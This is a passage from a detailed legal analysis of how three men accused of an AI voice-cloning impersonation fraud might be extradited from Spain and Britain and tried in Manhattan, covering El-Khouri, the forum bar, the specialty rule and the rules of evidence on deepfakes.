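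Prison conditions are a more concrete complaint. Defendants awaiting trial in Manhattan often go to the Metropolitan Detention Center in Brooklyn, where prisoners have endured long lockdowns, violence and poor medical care. In January 2024 a federal judge in Manhattan, Jesse Furman, refused to send a man there before his sentencing because of the conditions. His decision would help the defence because it came from the court that would try Soall and Hazan. But to stop an extradition, a defendant normally has to show that he personally faces a real risk, for example because he has an illness that the jail could not treat. Nothing public suggests that either man has such an illness. Spain could also ask for assurances about where the Americans would hold them.

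### How long the process could take

The closest comparison is Shalev, who allegedly used stolen identities to pose as a loan broker, defrauded more than 20 small and medium-sized businesses, and converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment Charges Dubai Resident with Fraud, Money Laundering, and Identity Theft Offenses* gives both dates in his case, so the time between them is certain. It does not report whether he consented to extradition.

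| Wanted man | Arrest in Spain | Surrender | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul Shalev | 15 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 130 days |
| Tyler Buchanan | June 2024 | April 2025 | About ten months |
| Stanislav Lisov | January 2017 | January 2018 | About a year |
| Hugo Carvajal | April 2019 | July 2023 | Four years and three months, almost two of them in hiding |

Abdellah Belmili, the Algerian accused of black-market fraud, left Spain for the United States on 18 June 2026, the day after police arrested Soall. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Algerian man arrested, extradited to the United States* does not say when Belmili was arrested in Spain, so his case cannot show how long extradition takes.

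Lisov's case is probably the best guide to a determined but ordinary challenge. He was a Russian programmer accused of creating software that stole from online bank accounts, and the request came from the same Manhattan office. Police arrested him at Barcelona airport in January 2017, and the National Court approved his extradition that summer, according to *Spain allows extradition of alleged Russian hacker to US*, an Agence France-Presse report reproduced by Dissent (2017). He reached New York in January 2018, so nearly half of his year in Spain came after the first ruling in the Americans' favour.

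On 25 October, Soall's case passed the 130 days that Shalev's took. Hazan's will do so on 13 December. Soall may be contesting extradition, but a slow translation or a busy court could also explain the delay. If their cases took as long as Lisov's, Soall would arrive in New York around June 2027 and Hazan in August. A real dispute over Soall's nationality could take longer, particularly if it went to the Constitutional Court. Spanish law generally allows up to two years of detention before trial in serious cases, with a possible extension of two more, and the same limits apply to someone awaiting extradition.

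## Extraditing Sheetrit from Britain

Sheetrit cannot use a nationality argument like Soall's. Britain extradites its own citizens, and no published account describes him as British. His best argument is that he handled the money from outside the United States. If he did, whether from Dubai or elsewhere, a 2025 UK Supreme Court ruling may stop Britain from extraditing him on the laundering counts, though probably not on the fraud counts.

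The latest news of Sheetrit's position is from November, when Law360 described him as "facing extradition from London." By early December 2026, there was no public report of a hearing, a court date or a ministerial decision, and neither Sheetrit nor his lawyer had said publicly whether he would fight extradition.

### The stages and their deadlines

Part 2 of the *Extradition Act 2003* governs American requests. The Home Secretary (Britain's interior minister) acts at the beginning and end of the process, and judges decide nearly everything in between. Most of the time limits below appear in the British government's guidance, *Extradition*.

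| Stage | Who decides | Test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Home Secretary | Is the request valid? | After a provisional arrest, the papers must reach the court within 65 days |
| Extradition hearing | District judge | Do the alleged acts qualify, and does any legal bar apply? | Must begin within two months |
| Extradition order | Home Secretary | Do any of three narrow prohibitions apply? | Two months, which the High Court can extend |
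| Appeal | High Court | Should the judge or minister have decided differently, with release as the result? | Application within 14 days |
| Surrender | British and American officials | | 28 days after the order, if nobody appeals |

The Home Secretary must issue the certificate if a proper American authority has requested the man for trial or punishment. The few grounds for refusing include a competing request from another country. *A Practical Guide to Extradition Law Post-Brexit* (Sternberg, Dobbs and colleagues, 2025) notes that a full request still needs a British arrest warrant to take effect. The certificate normally comes before the arrest, but it follows a provisional arrest.

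At the first hearing after a full request, the judge explains the request, tells the person that he may consent to extradition, decides on bail and sets a date for the extradition hearing, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. If police arrested Sheetrit provisionally, the extradition hearing must start within two months of the American papers' arrival. If the papers arrived on the last permitted day, 10 November, the hearing would have to start by about 10 January 2027. Judges at Westminster Magistrates' Court commonly open a hearing in time and then adjourn it, according to Peters & Peters' *Part 2 Requests (Rest of the World)*, so the deadline may have little practical effect.

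Crown prosecutors represent the United States at the hearing. The judge checks the papers and Sheetrit's identity, then decides whether the alleged acts amount to an extradition offence, whether any bar applies, and whether surrender would breach his human rights or be oppressive because of his health. If Sheetrit loses on all these points, the judge must send the case to the Home Secretary. The judge has no general power to refuse extradition because it seems harsh.

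Sheetrit would have four weeks to make his case to the Home Secretary. The Home Secretary can refuse extradition only if Sheetrit could face the death penalty, if the United States offers no specialty protection, or if Britain needs the consent of a third country that previously surrendered him. None of these seems to apply. Home Secretaries could once also refuse on human rights grounds. In 2012 Theresa May stopped the extradition of Gary McKinnon, who had broken into American military computers, because he might kill himself. Parliament moved such decisions to the judges the following year.

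An appeal needs the High Court's permission. A further appeal to the Supreme Court is possible only if the High Court certifies a point of law of general public importance.

Judges enforce some of the deadlines strictly. After police arrested the Israeli private investigator Amit Forlit at Heathrow in 2024, a judge released him because they had not brought him to court soon enough. "I have no discretion," the judge said, according to Arab News' *Israeli private eye arrested in UK over alleged hacking*. A missed deadline doesn't cancel the charges, though. The Americans tried again, and Forlit lost his fight against extradition in April 2025, as Reuters' *Israeli private eye loses extradition fight over US ‘hack and leak’ charges* (2025) reports.

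### Why the judge will not test the evidence

When the United States requests extradition from Britain, it has to supply only enough information to justify a British arrest warrant, which in practice means reasonable grounds for suspicion. Since 2004 it has not had to give the judge prima facie evidence of guilt. Canada, Australia and most European countries have the same exemption, but countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and India must provide this evidence. In those cases, the judge takes the prosecution's evidence at its strongest and asks whether a jury could convict on it, according to the Crown Prosecution Service.

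Critics say this makes the treaty lopsided. A British request to the United States must show a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime, and American judges apply their probable cause standard to it. In 2012, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee recommended that the government renegotiate the treaty so that both sides have the same obligations. Another objection is the hardship to the accused, who can spend years on bail or in custody before a trial far from home, and who cannot argue beforehand that the case against him is weak.

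The main reply, the Home Office's *A Review of the United Kingdom’s Extradition Arrangements* (2011), led by the retired appeal judge Sir Scott Baker, found no significant difference between probable cause and reasonable suspicion and advised against bringing back the prima facie test. American prosecutors also need probable cause to charge someone, so their requests to Britain normally meet that standard. The Home Office's *Extradition process* (2022) adds that the United States gets no special treatment under the 2003 Act and that the treaty does not guarantee surrender.

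Baker's reply answers the complaint about unequal standards well, but the one about not getting a hearing less well. Someone Britain wants extradited from the United States can contest probable cause before an American judge, whereas a grand jury in Manhattan hears only the prosecutors' side.

The lack of a hearing on the evidence may disadvantage Sheetrit more than most people facing extradition, because the public allegations against him amount to little more than the claim that he laundered proceeds. If the American file shows that he exchanged money for cryptocurrency but contains little evidence of what he knew, he might have had a real chance of defeating extradition under a prima facie test. Under the present rule, he would have to challenge that evidence in New York.

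### Matching the charges to British crimes

Britain has a dual criminality rule much like Spain's, with a threshold of one year in prison. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *Norris v Government of the USA* (2008) that judges should compare the conduct, not the names or elements of the offences. It therefore doesn't matter that Britain has no crime called wire fraud.

| American charge | Closest offence in England | English maximum |
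|---|---|---:|
| Wire fraud | Fraud by false representation, Fraud Act 2006 | 10 years |
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | Conspiracy to defraud | 10 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | Fraud by false representation | 10 years |
| Money laundering | Concealing, converting or transferring criminal property, Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 | 14 years |
| Conspiracy to launder money | Conspiracy to commit that laundering offence | 14 years |

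England has no general offence of identity theft, but posing as a chief executive to obtain money is clearly a false representation, so the two identity theft counts should be less of an obstacle to extradition in London than in Madrid.

The English laundering offences are broader than the American ones in one respect. A person commits them if he only suspects that the property comes from crime, whereas American prosecutors must prove that he knew. But the property must already be criminal when the laundering arrangement operates on it, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R v GH* (2015), a case about a man who had opened bank accounts for an insurance swindler. If one of the American counts charges sending a victim's payment abroad to promote the fraud, that payment may not qualify as laundering in England. A judge could still match the conduct to fraud, because the offence need not have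 the same name in both countries.

All this assumes that the conduct happened somewhere British law would reach, and that is where Sheetrit's lawyers have something to work with.

### The El-Khouri ruling

The case that could help Sheetrit most is the UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America* (2025). Joseph El-Khouri, a British and Lebanese national living in London, allegedly paid a middleman for secret information about forthcoming mergers of US-listed companies, then bet on their share prices through a British broker. A New York grand jury indicted him in 2019 on 17 counts of securities and wire fraud, according to the UK Supreme Court.

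Hardly any of this took place in America. The information came from two analysts in London, and the bets tracked American shares but did not involve buying them. El-Khouri allegedly rewarded the middleman partly by paying for a Greek yacht, a French chalet and two hotel stays in New York, and those stays were the only physical link to the United States.

Section 137 of the 2003 Act contains two versions of the dual criminality test, and a judge must choose between them according to where the conduct occurred:

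- For conduct in the requesting country, section 137(3) asks whether the same acts would be a crime if someone did them in Britain.
- For conduct outside it, section 137(4) asks whether British law would punish "equivalent conduct" in "corresponding circumstances". Red Lion Chambers' *El Khouri v Government of the United States* (2025) quotes both provisions.

The lower courts had applied section 137(3), reasoning that conduct happens in the United States if its intended effects are felt there. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. It held that conduct happens where the wanted person physically acts, leaving aside incidental details such as a hotel bill, and that El-Khouri had acted outside the United States.

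Section 137(4) therefore applied, and the judges had to imagine the case with Britain in place of the United States. Everything that happened outside the United States was treated as happening outside Britain, so El-Khouri's trades in London became trades abroad through a foreign broker. British insider dealing law covers a trade only if the dealer, the market or the broker is in the United Kingdom. His conduct would therefore not have been a British crime, and the court released him.

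Benson, Good and colleagues (2025), in *El-Khouri*, read the decision as a refusal to extradite where the link with the United States was tenuous. That describes the facts well, but the test does not depend on how strong the link is. A man in Spain who defrauded a hundred American hospitals by telephone would have a strong link with the United States and would still fall under section 137(4). Whether Britain could extradite him would depend on whether British law covers someone abroad who does the same to British hospitals, and British law reaches much further abroad for fraud than for insider dealing.

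### Applying the mirror image to Sheetrit

If the caller in the Missouri hospital system case was in Marbella and Sheetrit was in Dubai, the mirror image would involve a hospital in Leeds. Someone in Marbella would trick its accountant into sending $4.8 million abroad, and a man in Dubai would turn the money into cryptocurrency.

English courts could try the fraud because the Criminal Justice Act 1993 gives them jurisdiction if a relevant part of the crime happens in England, which for fraud includes the victim's loss. They could also try the conspiracy. In *Liangsiriprasert v Government of the USA* (1990), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, held that an agreement made abroad to commit a crime in England can be tried in England even if nobody has yet acted there. So the fraud and identity theft counts should meet the test in *El-Khouri*,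 at least for the American victims.

The laundering counts are at greater risk. Until 2025, prosecutors could have relied on *R v Rogers* (2014), in which the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man living in Spain who had let the proceeds of a fraud on British victims pass through accounts there. The allegation against Sheetrit is nearly the mirror image. In *El-Khouri* the Supreme Court said that *Rogers* was wrongly decided, because the appeal judges had used a definition written for other offences to extend the laundering law abroad. Macfarlanes' *A check on jurisdictional overreach* (2025) treats this part of the judgment as significant in its own right, since *Rogers* had stood for years.

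If the man in Dubai did all his work abroad, he could therefore argue that English law would not apply to him, and that Britain cannot extradite him for the equivalent American offence. Clifford Chance's *UK Supreme Court narrows test for extradition* (2025) stresses the effect on people who acted in Britain, as El-Khouri did, but the reasoning covers acts in any country other than the United States.

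American prosecutors could answer in several ways. The most promising argument relies on the money that allegedly went to accounts in the United States. If Sheetrit arranged for someone to move it from Miami to Lisbon, the equivalent transfer, with England in place of the United States, would start in England, and the Proceeds of Crime Act forbids removing criminal property from England. Prosecutors could also argue that the launderers agreed in advance to receive the stolen money, in which case the alleged conduct fits conspiracy to defraud, whatever the American count is called. And if Sheetrit did some of the work during a visit to the United States, the easier test might apply. The published allegations do not show whether the facts support any of these arguments.

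The British financial technology company's loss of $11.6 million is hard to fit within this test, as it is under American law. In the mirror image, that company is outside Britain. Unless the fraud involved an American account or had some other substantial link to the United States, its mirror image would take place entirely abroad, and English courts could not try it. A judge might not have to decide this point, because the conspiracy count also covers companies in Missouri, Florida and elsewhere.

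The judge must consider each offence separately, so Britain could plausibly extradite Sheetrit on the fraud and identity theft counts but refuse to do so on some or all of the laundering counts. He would then face trial mostly on the counts for which the public evidence against him is weakest, even though his main alleged role was laundering.

### Whether Britain is the better place for a trial

Since 2013 a rule known as the forum bar has allowed a judge to refuse extradition if a trial in Britain would better serve the interests of justice. It applies only if the wanted man carried out a substantial part of his own alleged activity in the United Kingdom. The judge then weighs a fixed set of factors, including where most of the loss occurred, the victims' interests, the availability of evidence, possible delay, the value of trying everyone involved together, the man's ties to Britain, and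 any prosecutor's view that Britain is the wrong place for the trial.

Sheetrit's lawyers could point out that the British company lost more than any other victim on the public list. The callers also allegedly posed as British lawyers, some of whom may be in London. The bar has blocked extradition before in a fraud case with a British victim. In 2018 the High Court refused to send Stuart Scott, a currency trader at HSBC, to Brooklyn over an allegation that he had traded ahead of a large order from the Edinburgh company Cairn Energy. He lived and worked in Britain, and most of the alleged harm had occurred there.

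The forum bar's initial requirement concerns what Sheetrit did in Britain, so a British victim is not enough to meet it. An arrest in Britain would not meet it either. Prosecutors link him to Israel and the Emirates, and nothing public suggests that he handled the proceeds while in Britain. If evidence emerged that he had worked from London, he could use the forum bar as well as *El-Khouri*, because London, like Dubai, counts as outside the United States under *El-Khouri*.

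Even then, the other factors seem to weigh against him. The five American victims on the list lost a total of about $20.4 million, or 64% of the itemised losses. The FBI has led the investigation, and the United States wants to try all three men in Manhattan. No British prosecution is publicly known. A prosecutor can also block the argument by certifying a formal decision not to bring charges in Britain, for instance because there is too little admissible evidence.

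Mike Lynch, the founder of the British software company Autonomy, had far stronger ties to Britain. American prosecutors accused him of inflating the company's value before Hewlett-Packard bought it. Much of the alleged conduct took place in Britain, but he failed to stop his extradition to San Francisco, where a jury acquitted him in 2024.

### Human rights, health and prison conditions

Sheetrit could cite the conditions at the Brooklyn jail, as Soall and Hazan could in Spain, and argue that being held there would breach the ban on inhuman treatment in the European Convention on Human Rights. But British judges usually accept an American assurance about how a particular prisoner will be treated. In January 2021, a district judge blocked the extradition of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, because of the risk of suicide. The High Court reversed her decision that December after the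 United States promised not to hold him under the harshest conditions.

Poor health can be grounds for refusing extradition even when general complaints about prisons fail. A judge must refuse extradition, or adjourn the case, if a person's physical or mental condition would make it unjust or oppressive. In 2018 the High Court refused to extradite Lauri Love, a British man whom prosecutors in Manhattan and two other districts had accused of hacking into government computers. He had Asperger syndrome, severe depression and eczema, and the judges thought he would probably become suicidal in an American prison. They also ruled in his favour on the forum bar, partly because his family's support in England was important to his health.

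Sheetrit would need medical evidence of that kind, and none is public. Family life in Britain could also help him, but no account mentions family there, and judges give a lot of weight to honouring extradition treaties. The theoretical 104-year maximum is unlikely to help much either, for the same reasons as in Spain. Britain does send alleged fraudsters to American jails. Associated Press' *He promised investors 10% gains. Now, he’s accused of using their money* (2025) reports the surrender of a financier accused of cheating investors who expected 10% a month.

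### What prosecutors could add after surrender

The specialty rule in the British treaty allows prosecutors in Manhattan to try Sheetrit on the charges for which Britain surrendered him, and on different charges arising from the same facts. They could rewrite the indictment a fourth time and charge the same calls as bank fraud, provided that Britain could have extradited him for that. Charging him with evading tax, or with laundering money for an unrelated group, would require the Home Secretary's consent. The rule does not protect him from prosecution for crimes committed after his surrender. It also stops applying if he stays in the United States after he is free to leave and has had time to do so.

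*El-Khouri* could therefore help Sheetrit even if it defeats only part of the request. If Britain refused the laundering counts, prosecutors could not simply bring them in New York anyway. They could probably still use evidence about the cryptocurrency to prove that he belonged to the fraud conspiracy, since specialty limits only the charges.

The same prosecutors faced this rule in the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They dropped a campaign finance charge in 2023 after the Bahamas said it had not meant to extradite him for it. They also postponed and later dropped the charges they had added after his arrival.

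In *United States v. Suarez* (2015), the Second Circuit held that a man extradited from Colombia could not raise a specialty violation himself when Colombia had not objected. If prosecutors violated the specialty rule in Sheetrit's case, his lawyers might first have to persuade the British government to object.

Consenting to extradition would speed up the process, but whether Sheetrit kept specialty protection would depend on the form of consent. Someone who consents under the 2003 Act keeps that protection but loses the right to appeal, according to Peters & Peters. The treaty also lets a person waive extradition altogether, which removes the protection.

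### How long it could take

If he consented as soon as the papers reached the court, the Home Secretary would have up to two months to order his extradition, and officials would normally have another 28 days to move him. If that time ran from 10 November, he would be in New York by early February 2027. Detelina Subeva's case was almost as quick. British police arrested her in January 2019 over the Mozambican loans that later led to Jean Boustani's trial and acquittal. She pleaded guilty in Brooklyn that May, without fighting extradition through the British courts.

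Contested cases are much slower. Forlit waited about a year after his arrest for the first judge's ruling, and the Home Secretary's decision and any appeal were still to come. Police arrested Lynch in February 2020, and he left for San Francisco in May 2023. James Wellesley, whom prosecutors accused of a $99 million wine fraud, was arrested in Britain in 2022, according to ICE, the American immigration and customs agency. He appeared in a New York court in July 2025.

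If his extradition takes as long as Lynch's did, Sheetrit would arrive in Manhattan around December 2029. His case could be faster, because he seems to have fewer arguments than Lynch had, and the High Court may refuse permission to appeal. But how far *El-Khouri* applies to laundering in third countries is a serious legal question, and a dispute about it could go to a higher court. If Soall and Hazan lose in Spain within a year or so, they could reach Manhattan long before him.

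## Trial in Manhattan: evidence and defences

### From arrival to verdict

Each man will probably arrive in New York in the custody of American agents and appear before a magistrate judge within a day or so. The judge explains the charges and the defendant's rights, and appoints a lawyer for a defendant who cannot afford one. The plea at this stage is nearly always not guilty, because the defendant has seen little of the evidence.

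Prosecutors will almost certainly ask the judge to keep him in jail. The law does not presume detention in fraud cases, so they must show that he is likely to flee and that no bail conditions would reliably bring him back to court. None of the three has a known home in the United States. If a defendant has spent a year or more resisting extradition, the judge may also count that against him.

Wealth may not do much to help a defendant get bail in Manhattan. When Mike Lynch reached San Francisco in 2023, a judge released him on a $100 million bond, under guards he paid for. Manhattan judges have less freedom to do this because the Second Circuit ruled in 2019, in Jean Boustani's case, that a rich defendant generally cannot stay out of jail by hiring his own guards. Boustani remained in custody until the jury acquitted him. A judge can also ask where bail money came from, which could make bail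 harder to get for someone accused of money laundering.

Prosecutors must then give the defence the man's recorded statements, the documents and devices they plan to use, and details of any expert testimony. The Constitution also requires them to disclose evidence that favours him, such as an employee's recollection that the false lawyer had an Australian accent. They may hold back their witnesses' earlier statements until those witnesses have testified, though in Manhattan they usually hand them over shortly before trial. The case involves thousands of alleged targets and bank accounts in nine countries, so the defence could need many months to read everything.

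About 90 per cent of federal defendants plead guilty, and around two per cent go to trial. At trial, the prosecution presents its evidence first. The defence does not have to call witnesses, and jurors may not hold a defendant's silence against him. The judge can acquit him on any count if the evidence is too weak to support a conviction. This may be Sheetrit's best chance on the fraud counts if the prosecution's evidence resembles its public statements. If the judge does not acquit, the 12 jurors must be unanimous to convict or acquit. If they cannot agree on a count, prosecutors may try him again on it.

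### When the defendants arrive months apart

Soall and Hazan would arrive in mid-2027 if Spain takes as long to extradite them as it took with Stanislav Lisov. Sheetrit would arrive at the end of 2029 if Britain takes as long as it did with Lynch. A judge would have to decide whether defendants who arrive earlier should wait to be tried with those who arrive later.

Federal courts prefer to hold a single trial for defendants who are charged together, which spares witnesses from testifying twice and avoids inconsistent verdicts. In *Zafiro v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that defendants are not entitled to separate trials merely because they blame each other. A judge should order separate trials only if a joint one would seriously risk compromising a specific trial right or the jury's ability to judge each defendant reliably. One such risk would arise if Soall had confessed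 to Spanish police and named Hazan, because Hazan could not cross-examine Soall if Soall chose not to testify.

The Speedy Trial Act requires a trial to begin within 70 days, which for these men would run from their first appearance in the Manhattan court. Judges can exclude time they spend considering motions, time lawyers need to prepare a complex case, and a "reasonable" period spent waiting for a co-defendant. A two-month wait for Hazan would be easy to justify, but it would be much harder to justify holding Soall in jail for two and a half years until Sheetrit arrived. Soall could also invoke his constitutional right to a speedy trial. He would have less success complaining about time spent in Spain, since courts usually blame defendants for delay they cause by fighting extradition.

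The most likely arrangement is therefore one trial for Soall and Hazan, then another for Sheetrit. The same prosecutors have gone ahead before without all of the accused. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* reports that three of the accused men arrived together on 7 August 2025 while a fourth was still at large.

If Sheetrit were tried later, his lawyers would have a transcript of the prosecution's case and could catch witnesses contradicting themselves, but Soall and Hazan would also have time to become witnesses against him.

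### What a cooperating defendant could offer

A defendant who cooperates usually pleads guilty, tells prosecutors everything he knows and agrees to testify, in the hope of a shorter sentence. The first defendant to cooperate has the most to offer them. In December 2022, while FBI agents were flying Sam Bankman-Fried from the Bahamas to New York, Manhattan prosecutors announced that two of his closest colleagues had already pleaded guilty. Both testified against him the following year.

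Soall could presumably explain who made the calls in the chief executives' names and what the men handling the money knew, which is the biggest gap in the public case against Hazan and Sheetrit. Hazan could trace the money and perhaps identify other customers. Prosecutors in Manhattan normally require a cooperator to admit all his crimes, including uncharged ones, so Hazan would have to account for the rest of the alleged $400 million. His lawyer would first want to settle how the specialty rule applies to those admissions.

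Cooperating might also delay Soall's sentencing until Sheetrit's trial, because prosecutors usually postpone a cooperator's sentencing until he has testified. Jurors would hear about his deal, and the defence would argue that Soall, already accused of lying for a living, was lying to get a shorter sentence.

A change to the hearsay rules could make a wavering cooperator more useful to prosecutors. Under the old rule, jurors could usually treat a witness's earlier, contradictory statement as proof of what it described only if the witness had made it under oath at a hearing or similar proceeding. An amendment allowing this for all such statements by trial witnesses, whether sworn or not, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, pending final approvals (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). If Soall told FBI agents that Sheetrit had listened to the calls and then denied it in court,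 the amendment would let jurors accept the earlier statement as fact.

### The "Lawyer Call" script

The handwritten script is the most direct public evidence against Soall. ABC News quotes prosecutors as alleging that he used it "when speaking with and defrauding victims". If they prove this, it would undermine any claim that he was a real intermediary who believed in the deal.

To get the handwritten script admitted, prosecutors would have to connect it to Soall. A police officer could say where it was found, and someone who knows Soall's handwriting could identify it. Judges can also order a defendant to provide a handwriting sample, because the Supreme Court does not treat samples as self-incriminating testimony. The script's contents might be better proof than the handwriting. If an employee in Missouri remembered unusual phrases that also appear in the script, the defence would struggle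 to call it an unused draft. Hearsay rules should not keep the script out, because prosecutors would not be offering its false statements as true.

His lawyers could say that someone else wrote the script, that it is undated, or that having it does not prove he made a call. They would probably fail if they argued that Spanish police found it in an unlawful search. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The same reasoning would apply to a foreigner's phone or laptop in Marbella.

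The script is much weaker evidence against Hazan and Sheetrit. It could help prove that a fraud took place, but the fact that Soall kept it does not show that either of them had read it or knew what he was doing with it.

### Hazan's alleged boast

The hearsay rule would not keep Hazan's alleged boast out of his trial, because a defendant's own words are admissible against him. Edelson does not report whether Hazan made it in a text message, on a tapped telephone or to an informant. A message from his phone would be hard to deny, but an informant's recollection would count only if jurors believed the informant.

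The boast could prove that he understood how laundering works and knew that the money in this case was dirty. The harder issue is that jurors might also conclude he is guilty because he has a criminal character. Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using other crimes to make that argument, but allows them as evidence of knowledge or intent. Most of the $400 million must have come from outside this scheme, so his lawyers would ask the judge to exclude the figure, or at least the claim that he had been laundering since 1994. A judge might admit a shortened version and tell jurors to consider it only as evidence of what he knew.

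If jurors hear the defendant's boast that he was "number one all over the world" at laundering money, the defence could argue that he was trying to impress a customer and that the claim can't be verified. That argument would be less persuasive if records showed tens of millions of dollars passing through his accounts.

Prosecutors would have trouble using the boast against Sheetrit. One conspirator's statement is admissible against another only if he made it during the conspiracy and to further it. The judge must find it more likely than not that these conditions are met. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) traces this standard to the 1987 case *Bourjaily v. United States*. Showing off at dinner would not further the conspiracy, though reassuring a partner that the money would be safe might.

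### Bank and cryptocurrency records

The case against Hazan and Sheetrit may depend on records, which can show who controlled the receiving accounts and when each man became involved. Bank records rarely require a live witness. A federal statute lets prosecutors use foreign business records, such as those of a bank in Bratislava, with a written certification from someone at the company. Defence lawyers would usually do better to argue that the name on an account belongs to a hired front man, or that several people shared the password, than to claim that a bank invented a transfer.

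The public record of cryptocurrency transfers does not name the owners, so investigators typically use software to group addresses that seem to belong to one person, then look for where the money reached an exchange that had checked a customer's passport. In the 2024 trial of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the Bitcoin Fog mixing service, a federal judge in Washington admitted expert testimony based on such software despite defence objections that nobody had established the software's error rate. The jury convicted him. A wallet's recovery phrase on a defendant's phone would be stronger evidence than any software's grouping of addresses.

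Prosecutors may also point to Sheetrit's spending. Edelson reports that he publicly showed off luxury cars and a $200,000 computer. This is weak evidence of laundering, because he ran a marketing company that could have paid for them. The spending would matter only if his lawful income was clearly too small to cover such purchases.

### The employees' testimony

The targeted employees can describe the email, the calls and the instruction to pay, which would prove the deception and show why it worked. The employee at the New York investment firm could be especially useful, because the attempt there may establish venue in Manhattan and colleagues in the operations department could confirm what happened. Employees of the companies that lost money could show that the same method succeeded elsewhere.

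None of this identifies the caller unless an employee can recognise the voice. The rules of evidence allow a witness to identify a voice heard only by telephone, and a court can require a defendant to provide a voice sample, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Dionisio* (1973). But people are bad at recognising strangers' voices, and by mid-2027 the October 2024 attempt will be more than two and a half years old. An employee who had seen Soall's photograph in the news and then heard only his sample could easily come to believe it matched. The defence would challenge that identification forcefully but treat the employee gently, since jurors will probably sympathise with someone who was tricked.

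### Hazan's 2008 conviction

The Manhattan prosecutors mentioned Hazan's conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud in their press release, but they may never be able to tell a jury about it. They can use it to attack his honesty only if he testifies. Rule 609 would then ordinarily let them use a recent conviction for a crime of dishonesty without the judge weighing its value as evidence against its unfairness to him.

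Hazan's conviction is not recent. If more than ten years have passed since a conviction or release from confinement, whichever is later, prosecutors who want to use the conviction must give written notice and persuade the judge that its value as evidence substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. That is hard when the old crime resembles the new charge, because jurors may take the old crime as a sign that he committed the new one. Hazan's release date is not public, but a trial in 2027 would fall within the ten years only if he stayed in prison until about 2017.

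The current rule doesn't specify when the ten years end. Furman notes that different courts have used the date of indictment, the start of the trial and the day the witness testifies, and his committee has recommended the start of the trial. The choice would affect Hazan only if he had served most of a decade. He would also have to testify to preserve his right to appeal a ruling against him, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Luce v. United States* (1984).

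Prosecutors could instead offer the conviction under rule 404(b), to show that Hazan understood bank fraud. This argument looks weak unless the old scheme was very similar, and the published accounts don't give its details. Even so, his lawyers would have to be careful, because if he told the jury that he had never knowingly touched stolen money, the judge might admit evidence that would otherwise be kept out.

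### Proving that a voice was synthetic

Prosecutors could prove the impersonation most simply by having the real chief executive testify to never having made the call. The fraud counts do not require them to prove that software produced the voice. But they have made the technology central to their public account, so jurors may question the rest of the case if prosecutors cannot support that claim.

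None of the published accounts mentions a recording of a call. If one exists, prosecutors must authenticate it under rule 901, which Capra (2024) quotes as requiring evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party offering it claims. This standard is low, and prosecutors would claim only that the recording is of a call the employee received, which the employee could confirm. They would not claim that the chief executive was speaking.

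To prove that the voice is synthetic, prosecutors would need an expert whose method the judge finds reliable. Software that detects deepfakes can fail on new voice generators, and telephone compression removes some of the detail it relies on. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson told rule-makers in October that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Her prediction was about images rather than voices, but a careful prosecutor would still not base the case on a detector.

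Files and account records would be better evidence. A seized laptop might contain clips from a chief executive's interviews, a voice model made from them and a sound file matching the recorded call. A voice-cloning company might have records of who uploaded the clips and who paid for the service.

Prosecutors could use the same material to prove that the caller used voice-cloning software, even without a recording. The employee would testify that the caller sounded exactly like the chief executive, telephone records would show when the call took place, and the laptop might show that someone opened a model of the executive's voice minutes earlier. A cooperating defendant could explain how the group did it. If the employee's memory were the only evidence, jurors could find that somebody impersonated the chief executive, but they could not safely decide whether the caller used software or was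 a talented mimic.

### Proving who was speaking

Voice cloning makes it harder to identify who was speaking on a call. If Soall, Hazan or an unknown associate used software that converted his speech into a chief executive's voice, comparing the recording with his natural voice might reveal little. Prosecutors would have to rely on the account that placed the call, the internet address it came from, a phone's location or messages exchanged during the conversation. A message such as "he wants to talk to the lawyer now", sent while the employee was on the line, would be strong evidence linking its sender to the call.

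The lawyer's calls may be easier to trace to a defendant, because the caller may have used his own voice. A former colleague of Soall's could then identify him on a recording. If the lawyer's voice was also synthetic, prosecutors would again need the accounts and devices. Finding one of those devices in a defendant's home would help, but the defence could still say that a visitor had used it.

### Proposed rules on AI-generated evidence

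A defendant could also claim that evidence against him was faked with AI. If the only proof of Hazan's boast were an audio file, he might say that an associate had cloned his voice. That would not be far-fetched, since the group allegedly used AI to impersonate people.

Today the judge would admit the file if a reasonable juror could find it genuine, and Hazan could dispute it in front of the jury. According to Furman, draft rule 901(c) would first require Hazan to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone had fabricated the file with generative AI. A bare claim that anything can be faked would not be enough. If he presented such evidence, prosecutors would have to persuade the judge that the file was more likely than not authentic.

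Brinsa describes a proposed list of warning signs that could support such a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the file. These signs would be most useful against a recording from an informant. Brinsa also recounts a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. The material led to an indictment that prosecutors later had dismissed, though nobody has established that AI produced the material.

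The draft amendment would make little difference to recordings of the false chief executives, because it does not apply when a party offers a deepfake in order to prove that it is one. The committee responsible, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, decided in May 2026 that no amendment was warranted for now, partly because of a survey of federal judges. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had faced a deepfake challenge, a figure that leaves out any deepfakes nobody questioned.

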